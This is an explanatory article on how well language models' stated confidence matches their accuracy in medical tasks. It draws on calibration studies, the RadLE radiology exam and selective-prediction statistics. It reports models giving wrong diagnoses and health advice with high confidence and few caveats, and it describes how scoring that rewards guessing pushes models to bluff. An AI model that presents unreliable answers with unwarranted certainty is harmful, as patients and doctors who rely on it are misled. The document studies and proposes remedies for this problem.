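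Omar and colleagues report that the models' average confidence differed by only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points between right and wrong answers, with the largest difference in GPT-4o. However, their detailed results show a difference of 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. Four of the twelve models, including GPT-3.5 and Qwen2-7B, were more confident on average when they were wrong.

Qwen2-7B was overconfident by about 30 points. GPT-4o's average confidence was 11 points below its accuracy, and its confidence was nearly as low for right answers as for wrong ones. If its confidence figures follow a bell curve with the reported spread, their AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones is about 0.60. Under that assumption, a doctor who accepted only answers with a confidence above 62% would discard about half of them, and 79% of the rest would be right, compared with 74% of all answers.

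Recalibrating GPT-4o's confidence figures would move most of them fairly close to 74%, making them well calibrated but of little help in deciding which answers to check.

### Newer models

Tests on medical questions from the summer of 2026 still show large differences between models. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy and first in calibration. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 series, larger models were better calibrated. Choosing a model by its exam score is therefore a poor way to get reliable confidence figures.

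*ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* asked two chatbots to examine recordings of the heart's electrical activity and find heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. ChatGPT's average confidence was 75% when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. Gemini's averages were 94% and 93%. Gemini's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.40, and it would have scored 0.25 by giving 50% every time.

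A high ECE can reflect underconfidence as well as overconfidence. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compared Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on four types of blistering disease of the mouth. Their Brier scores for the chosen diagnosis were almost the same, 0.104 and 0.109, but the ECE was 0.25 for Claude and 0.08 for Gemini. Claude was probably underconfident, because overconfidence that produced the same ECE would usually produce a much worse Brier score. For example, a model that is right every time and always reports 75% confidence has an ECE of 0.25 but a Brier score of only 0.06. Underconfidence of this kind mostly leads doctors to check answers unnecessarily.

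The problem persists in more recent models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) reports a test of general question answering on models from six laboratories. When the evidence was presented clearly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Their average confidence was 98.5%, but only 83% were right. When the evidence was buried, 118 answers had a stated confidence of 90% or more, averaging 98.4%, and 81% were right. Only five answers had lower confidence, and one of them was right, so the model's rare doubts were informative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clear evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence. Across all six laboratories, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%.

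### Missing information

Exam questions list the right answer among the options and usually give enough detail to find it. In practice, patients forget symptoms, and test results may not have arrived. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy on complete questions will be overconfident on incomplete ones unless its confidence drops as much as its accuracy does.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested this with 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, keeping all the clinical details. In one experiment, they added warnings of increasing strength to the intact questions, from a note that some details might be incomplete to an instruction to answer cautiously. In the other, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted a wrong answer as unsafe if its stated confidence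 was 80% or more.

The first table compares the original questions with the same questions under the strongest warning.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE | Unsafe errors, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 0.04 → 0.05 | 3.4% → 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 0.12 → 0.08 | 18.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 0.19 → 0.18 | 24.8% → 16.2% |
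| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 0.17 → 0.15 | 22.2% → 21.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 0.49 → 0.47 | 49.8% → 49.2% |

Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models fail to respond to uncertainty, but the result supports a weaker claim. The warnings were false, since nothing was missing, and accuracy hardly changed, so a well-calibrated model should have kept the same confidence, as GPT-5 nearly did. The other four models were overconfident even without a warning, and Mistral-7B gave almost every wrong answer with high confidence. For GPT-4o-mini, the warning reduced unsafe errors by about a third, partly because some confidence figures fell below the 80% threshold.

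The second experiment is harder on all five models:

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Stated confidence | ECE | Unsafe errors, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 0.49 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 0.49 | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 0.76 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 0.60 | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 97.0% | 0.81 | 82.8% |

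GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made far fewer unsafe errors. About 23% of its wrong answers had a confidence of 80% or more, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. Its average confidence rightly fell when the correct option was missing, but only by 12 points, which is much too little.

The low abstention rates may exaggerate the problem. If a question describes a disease completely and only its name is missing from the options, the model has enough information, and the accurate answer would be "none of these." A model that picks the closest remaining option is wrong, but it hasn't necessarily ignored missing evidence. It's also unclear what a confidence percentage means when a model chooses "insufficient information." GPT-5's ECE is larger than the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, so some of its confidence figures must have been too low. It may have abstained and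 reported low confidence to express the same doubt. A more realistic test would remove a laboratory result or the duration of a symptom and have doctors judge which cases are still solvable.

The second experiment also found that a model's stated confidence can differ widely from its word probabilities. Llama-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 97%, but its word probabilities gave the chosen option only 28%, barely above the 25% expected from a random pick among four options. Mistral-7B's figures were 99.8% and 66%. GPT-4o's two measures differed by only two percentage points, and both were far too high. OpenAI's interface did not provide word probabilities for GPT-5.

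Another possible mismatch is an unfamiliar subject, including questions whose right answer depends on the patient's country. *TCMQA* (2026) tested models on traditional Chinese medicine and measured their confidence as the margin by which their word probabilities favoured the chosen option. On average, the margin was 9.5 units larger for right answers than for wrong ones in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 3.1 units larger in Qwen3.5-9B, which was about as accurate. In two other models, it was less than 1 unit larger. Part of the difference between the Qwen models arises because Qwen3.5's margins all lie in a narrower range. The way developers train each model probably matters too, because unfamiliarity alone should not make confidence separate right answers from wrong ones so differently in models of similar accuracy.

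### Confident answers to ordinary health questions

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health don't give it four answers to choose from. In a study published in BMJ Open in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues audited five free chatbots. In February 2025 they gave each chatbot 50 prompts about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts rated the answers. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without medical training to ineffective treatment or harm.

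HealthDay (2026) reports that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* adds that the chatbots consistently answered with certainty and few caveats, and refused only two questions. Open-ended prompts produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Multiple-choice tests may therefore underestimate how often confident errors reach patients.

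According to ScienceAlert, Grok had the highest share of problematic answers at 58%, followed by ChatGPT at 52% and Meta AI at 50%. BMJ Group says 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic. That is hard to reconcile with its statement that overall quality did not differ significantly between the chatbots, because Grok alone would then account for 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

Tiller and colleagues designed the prompts to push chatbots towards misinformation and acknowledge that this may have inflated the results, so the percentages are not error rates for ordinary use. The chatbots were also old versions, which PsyPost lists as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. The audit measured the tone of the answers rather than confidence as a percentage, so it can't show how well calibrated the chatbots were.

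A lack of training data probably does not explain these errors, since nutrition and sport are among the most discussed subjects online. BMJ Group points out that chatbots learn from forums and social media as well as from science. If a false claim is common in a model's training data, the model may repeat it confidently even though the question closely resembles that data. Asking the question many times would not reveal the error, because the answers would agree.

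### What post-training does to calibration

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Post-training turns the resulting base model into an assistant, first with examples of good answers and then usually with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check of whether an answer is right.

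OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made it widely known that post-training can make a model's confidence less reliable. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers closely matched how often they were right on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. After post-training, its calibration was significantly worse. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities.

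*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) confirmed the effect in six openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers tested each model on MMLU before and after post-training. Post-trained models normally receive questions in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, so the researchers also tested them without that format.

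| Version | Average accuracy | Average ECE of word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Post-trained, without chat format | 71.8% | 0.19 |
| Post-trained, with chat format | 72.9% | 0.22 |

Post-training therefore did most of the damage, and the chat format added a little more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models, one option at a time, how confident they were that each of the four options was right. For the post-trained models in chat format, the stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.61. Exactly a quarter of the options were right, so if the percentages were too high throughout, the average confidence was about 86%. Because the four options exclude one another, it should have been no more than 25%.

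The models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own. When the same answer appeared in the user's message instead, average confidence fell by 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings such as "high". The researchers recommend this as an easy correction, since anyone can paste a chatbot's answer into a new message and ask how likely it is to be right. It improved calibration in their tests, but three of every four answers there were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in all answers would have helped. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether the method also makes wrong answers easier to pick out.

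Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why base models are calibrated. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on a set of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Making the answer slightly less likely on all of these questions would lower the logarithmic loss, which is a proper scoring rule. Pretraining consists of small changes that lower this loss, so it should remove the error. However, the model can learn this change only if it can predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed.

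Many kinds of reinforcement learning do not have this property. Suppose answer A is right on 60% of a set of similar questions and answer B on the other 40%, and the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, compare two strategies:

Answering A 60% of the time and B 40%: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Always answering A: 0.60

The reward favours giving the same answer every time. Agreement among repeated answers rises to 100%, while accuracy is 60%.

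More than 650 experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues fit this account. Measured by agreement, base models that answered directly were almost always well calibrated, even very small ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the one trained only on example answers, a method that still uses the logarithmic loss, was better calibrated than the one then trained with Direct Preference Optimization, which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs. Calibration seems to depend more on what the training rewards than on whether post-training takes place.

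Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, because a model that works through a hard problem cannot predict its final answer in advance. In base models, this made confidence too low. On school mathematics, the models' most common answer was nearly always right, but they gave it much less than 100% of the time.

Post-training causes overconfidence even on questions where the base model was well calibrated. Mismatched data is a separate cause, and the two can add up. The explanation for good calibration in base models covers only questions that resemble the pretraining text, so even a base model without post-training might be overconfident about a rare disease. Tests that reward guessing add to the pressure on developers to produce models that always answer.

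### A reward for accurate confidence

If the reward causes the problem, changing it might solve it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, discusses how uncertain the answer is and states a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

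reward = c − (q − c)²

The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. A right answer at 100% confidence scores 1, while a wrong answer scores −1 at 100% confidence and 0 at 0%.

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is then

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating the true probability is best for any given answer. The average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence gives an average reward of 0.49, and stating 100% gives 0.40. Choosing an answer with a 20% chance of being right and stating 20% gives only 0.04.

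Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, the 70% answer would score −0.21 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence would score 0, the highest possible score. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration could encourage such absurd answers.

The proof also requires a scoring rule with bounded penalties, such as the Brier score. Logarithmic loss is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 at best, and the absurd answer would again score higher, with 0.

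The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest. The model was therefore trained on some questions with missing information, a condition that the medical test only approximated by deleting an answer option. The researchers then tested the model on similar questions and on six other collections, covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and advanced science.

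| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUC | Six other collections: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

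The AUC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. After ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy and ECE add up to 100% and the AUC is 0.50, so the model must have stated a confidence of nearly 100% almost every time. RLCR reduced the ECE from 37% to 3% and lost only about one point of accuracy. It also raised the AUC, which recalibrating with a single formula, such as temperature scaling, cannot do.

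The base model's ECE of 0.53 is consistent with the good calibration of base models described earlier, because Damani and colleagues measured stated confidence rather than word probabilities or agreement. Pretraining does little to train a model to state accurate percentages.

Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the extra discussion of uncertainty. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a percentage reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip this analysis, which more than halved the length of its responses.

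On the six unfamiliar collections, RLCR had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21, less than half that of ordinary reinforcement learning but seven times its ECE on HotpotQA. A separate confidence model did only slightly worse on the same six, at 0.24, though RLCR's confidence scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Image classifiers showed a similar pattern, in that a temperature fitted at one hospital was often wrong at the next.

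Training on mathematics with RLCR similarly reduced the ECE, from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics problems and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. A variant first trained on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis was better calibrated on the other subjects, with an ECE of 0.18, but less accurate, at 44% against 51% for plain RLCR.

None of these collections consists of patient cases, and the experiments used one small model, so the size of any benefit in medicine is unknown. A medical version would need many cases with reliable answers, including some that lack the decisive finding, where confidence should be low. Damani and colleagues also found that the model's percentages still contradicted one another on unfamiliar questions. Its confidences in incompatible answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%, though the excess was smaller than after ordinary training.

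## A radiology exam that penalises confident mistakes

Patients and trainee radiologists also ask chatbots for diagnoses from X-rays and other scans. Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) tests how well general-purpose models diagnose difficult cases. The CRASH Lab, a research group at Ashoka University in India, released it in September 2025. A second version, released in 2026, deducts points for confident mistakes.

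### Fifty hard cases

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the exam. Radiologists from several institutions contributed images, and two specialists chose 50 of them: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each image had to have a single clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models gave one diagnosis per case. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer earned half a point. Each model took the test three times.

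| Reader | Accuracy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
| Trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

Longer reasoning barely improved accuracy: in a separate test, GPT-5 scored 25% at its lowest effort setting and 26% at its highest, while the average time per case rose from 10 to 66 seconds. The models were instructed to leave out any statement of uncertainty, so this version of the exam measured accuracy but not confidence.

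Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro did much better on the same 50 cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) explains that reports of its score differ because the lab tested it in two ways. The model scored 51% in a single run through Google's web interface. It averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface (59%, 52% and 60%), where it was set to think longer. With only 50 cases, each figure has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so the two results are compatible.

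The model's lead over the trainees is less certain. The lab compared it with the trainees' overall score of 45%, but the original paper also reports that they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Those figures average 56% when weighted by the number of cases, and a breakdown by body part gives 55%. If the breakdowns are right and the overall figure is wrong, Gemini 3 Pro was about level with the trainees.

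### Rare diseases and routine scans

Some of GPT-5's mistakes suggest that it favoured common diagnoses. Several chest images showed rare conditions such as scimitar syndrome, in which a vein from the lung drains to the wrong place, but GPT-5 mostly diagnosed acute illnesses such as pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. Datta and colleagues think this is probably because such illnesses are plentiful in the public image collections used for training. They infer this from the model's written reasoning, which does not establish the cause.

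A model can be well calibrated on average and still make confident mistakes about a rare kind of patient. An exam made up of such patients exposes those mistakes, but it greatly overstates how often the model would be wrong in an ordinary clinic. A model that answers "pneumonia" with 99% confidence on 1,000 scans might be right about 990 of them and still get every question wrong in an exam that used only the other 10.

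Language models also have trouble with facts that appear only once in their training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been through pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Diseases do have patterns, so the theorem does not give an error rate for rare diagnoses, but it does show why more text about common conditions would not necessarily help with uncommon ones.

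RadLE also differs from a radiologist's usual work because every case has a diagnosis to find, so its scores give little information about how often a model would report disease in a healthy person. Readers get one image, whereas a radiologist can normally look at earlier scans and the patient's history. Scores also depend heavily on which cases are chosen. Datta and colleagues cite another study in which OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on exam-style radiology cases, which was not statistically different from the experts' score.

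### A version that allows "I don't know"

RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists. Each model rates its confidence in an answer from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence answer earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

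The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Each case is worth at most 10 points, so the gap of about 231 points is equivalent to 23 fully confident mistakes on cases where "I don't know" would have lost no points.

The gap in accuracy was much smaller. Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct diagnoses of any model, nearly as many as the radiologists, but scored fewer points than Claude Fable 5. Since it was about as accurate as the radiologists, most of the gap between its score and theirs must come from its confidence ratings. It either lost more points on wrong answers or gained fewer on right ones.

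Models with openly available weights and models built for medicine did worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The lab says several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often. *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology* (Yesil, 2026) reports a related pattern in clinical language models, in which larger models and more computing power raise average accuracy but also the risk of confident errors that contradict the evidence. Yesil's piece is a brief news summary, so it is weaker evidence than the exam results.

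The lab plans to add new models as they appear and has announced a full paper. The ranking may change quickly, as it did in the two months after the first version.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess might earn a point but leaving the question blank guarantees zero.

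Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that models keep guessing under this scoring because developers use test scores to choose training data and methods. They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors, but it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

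The remedy they favour is an old one, a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and an abstention scores zero, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner therefore sets

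L = t / (1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3 points, and 90% requires 9. The preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives 2 points for the 75% threshold, which is a misprint. With that penalty, answering would raise the expected score whenever confidence was above 67%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses the corrected figure of 3 in its tests.

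Kalai and colleagues also want examiners to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Each cell in the table shows the result without the safeguard, then with it. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the reported scores.

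| Model | Right, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Score with a stated 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard removed two-thirds of GPT-5's errors but also lowered its share of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty, every model scored better when it used the safeguard.

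Telling the models the penalty for wrong answers did not make them cautious enough. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) states that a scoring rule gives a model a reason to abstain but does not ensure that the model can estimate its chance of being right. A model may also fail to act on the estimate it has. If it reports 60% confidence and still answers when the penalty is 9, its expected score by its own estimate is −3 points. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a test for this that raises the penalty and compares each decision to answer with the model's reported confidence.

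Real users seldom tell an AI system that wrong answers will be penalised, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore tests commercial systems that look up documents before answering, without telling them how they will be scored. This measures how the products behave as sold. Each error loses 4 points, so a system should answer only if it is more than 80% confident.

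Developers can also build the penalty into training, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty teaches a model only one confidence threshold for answering. A hospital might accept 50% confidence for a suggestion that a radiologist will check, but want well over 90% for a report that nobody will check. The hospital would then need either two models or one that reliably follows a stated threshold.

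### What RadLE's points reward

The Decoder describes equal gains and losses at high confidence but does not list the points for each level. If they are also equal at the lower levels, the rule has a weakness. Suppose a reader can stake s points on an answer, winning s if it is right and losing s if it is wrong. The expected score is

p × s − (1 − p) × s = (2p − 1) × s

When p is above 50%, this grows with s, so the best choice is always the highest confidence level. When p is below 50%, the best choice is "I don't know". The levels in between are therefore never best, and a reader with a 55% chance of being right should claim full confidence, just like a reader with a 99% chance.

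Such a rule discourages bad guesses. A model that was right on 30% of the cases and claimed full confidence on all of them would score −800, while one that always abstained would score zero. But the rule also penalises accurate reports of confidence. Someone who is 70% sure and reports medium confidence earns fewer points on average than someone equally sure who claims to be certain. If the radiologists reported their doubts honestly, their score understates how much they knew. Training a model to do well on the exam would teach it to sound certain whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

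Losses that grow faster than gains would fix this. The table compares a symmetric scale, assuming evenly spaced levels, with an invented alternative that also has a maximum of 10 points.

| Confidence level | Symmetric: right / wrong | Alternative: right / wrong | Chance of being right at which the alternative favours this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 / −2.5 | +3 / −1 | 25% to 50% |
| 2 | +5 / −5 | +7 / −5 | 50% to 75% |
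| 3 | +7.5 / −7.5 | +9 / −11 | 75% to 90% |
| 4 | +10 / −10 | +10 / −20 | Above 90% |

On the alternative scale, moving from level 3 to level 4 gains 1 more point if the answer is right and loses 9 more if it is wrong. By the formula for L, the move raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. Someone with a 60% chance of being right would average 1.4, 2.2, 1.0 and −2.0 points at levels 1 to 4, so level 2 is the best choice. On the symmetric scale, the same person would choose level 4. The Brier reward used to train a chatbot in the previous section works on the same principle, with a continuous scale instead of four steps.

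A single total also doesn't separate knowledge from caution. On a symmetric scale, a reader could reach 988.7 points by answering every case with full confidence and getting 75% right. Another could reach the same total by diagnosing 49% of the cases correctly with full confidence and answering "I don't know" to the rest. The second reader would be safer to leave unsupervised but would create much more work for colleagues.

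### Handing cases to a radiologist

RadLE 2.0 has a separate index for handing over cases, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it answers itself (its coverage), and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first on this index, although Claude Fable 5 had a higher overall score and Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate. The Decoder reports that Meta had recently cut the model's rate of false answers nearly in half because the model declined to answer more often. By contrast, xAI's Grok 4.5 had more knowledge than its predecessor but was also more confident in its wrong answers.

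Frequent abstention is useful only if the model abstains mostly on cases it would have got wrong. *I-CALM* (2026) tests this by asking the model for its best guess after each abstention. Suppose a model would get 100 of 200 cases right if it answered them all, but it abstains on 80. If those 80 are chosen at random, it will be right on about half of the other 120. If it would have got 70 of the 80 wrong, it will be right on 90 of the 120, or 75%. The abstention rate is 40% either way, so the rate alone cannot show whether the model is abstaining on the right cases.

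A handover also helps only if the radiologist does better than the model on the cases it hands over, which is not guaranteed on images as hard as RadLE's. The Hebrew news report *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026) describes an Israeli study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals reading difficult X-rays were right about 37% of the time but remained very confident. The radiologist may therefore be as overconfident as the model. A fair test of handover would measure the accuracy of the model and the radiologist together, including on the cases the model hands over.

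Relying on AI may also make doctors worse at the cases it refers back to them. The Decoder cites a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so other changes in patients or staff could explain part of the fall.

### Doctors and confident advice

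A confident mistake does the most harm when a doctor accepts it. Shryock (2026), in *AI's new prescription*, reports that intensive-care doctors often defer to AI systems they consider reliable, even against their own judgement. Doctors and patients are also more likely to accept wrong advice from a system that seems authoritative. Shryock mentions these findings only briefly and gives no figures, so they do not show how often deference changes a diagnosis. They are consistent with what happened with Watson for Oncology, whose advice swayed doctors new to breast cancer more than it swayed specialists.

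In 2026, Sebastián Cajas Ordoñez, Leo Anthony Celi and other researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed in BMJ Health and Care Informatics adding modules to existing medical AI systems that compare the system's confidence with the evidence for its answer. They call the main measure the Epistemic Virtue Score. If the confidence is higher than the evidence supports, the system would pause, alert the doctor to the mismatch, and request a specific test or suggest consulting a specialist. This would be more useful than "I don't know" because the doctor would learn what information is missing.

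It is hard to judge how much confidence the evidence supports. If a module learned to do this from the same hospitals as the model it checks, both could be wrong about unfamiliar patients. For example, in one RadLE case, GPT-5 reported cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed an inherited kidney disease. A check that relied on GPT-5's own description of the scan would have found plenty of evidence for that diagnosis.

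The MIT group is building its framework into systems based on MIMIC, a database of hospital records, and introducing it to doctors at Beth Israel Lahey Health in Massachusetts. MIMIC's records come from a hospital in that health system, so a good result there would not show whether the warnings appear when patients differ from those in the database.

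## How many local labels it takes to trust a model's confidence

Before a hospital lets a model answer some questions without a radiologist's review, it has to decide how confident the model must be. In the usual arrangement, called selective prediction, the model answers a case if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. Raising the threshold usually reduces errors among the accepted answers, but it also lowers coverage, the share of cases the model answers.

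To find out how many accepted answers are wrong, the hospital needs local labels, which are cases from its own patients for which experts have established the right answer. Labelling takes specialists' time, so whether selective prediction saves any work depends largely on how many labels the hospital needs.

### What a run of correct answers proves

Suppose a hospital checks n accepted answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.95ⁿ:

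58 answers: 0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051

59 answers: 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485

After 59 correct answers and no wrong ones, the hospital can say with 95% certainty that the error rate is below 5%. To say with the same certainty that it is below 1%, the hospital needs 299 correct answers and no wrong ones, since 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495. For 20%, 14 are enough.

Each error raises the number of answers the hospital needs. At the 5% limit, it needs 93 in total if it finds one error and 124 if it finds two. A good model can also fail the test by bad luck. If 2% of its accepted answers are wrong, it has a 30% chance of getting 59 right in a row. Only accepted answers count toward the 59, so if the model accepts a quarter of all cases, the hospital has to label about 236 cases.

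### Learn-then-Test

This calculation is valid for one threshold that the hospital chose in advance. If it tries 100 thresholds on the same labels and keeps the one with the best results, that threshold may have passed by luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, propose a procedure that allows for this:

1. List the candidate thresholds.
2. For each one, suppose that its true error rate is above the limit, and calculate how likely it would then be to see so few errors. This probability is the p-value.
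3. Keep the thresholds with a small enough p-value, after correcting for the number of tests.
4. Of those, use the one with the highest coverage.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistake by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each p-value has to be below 0.0005, so showing that the error rate is under the 5% limit takes 149 answers with no errors instead of 59.

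Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem. The hospital tests the strictest threshold first, moves down one at a time, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5%, because the hospital can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The hospital must fix the order before it looks at the labels. A very strict threshold may accept too few answers to pass any test, which would end the sequence at once. In their test on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images.

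*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that the procedure controls the error rate regardless of the original model's quality. With a poor model, the hospital gets low coverage or none.

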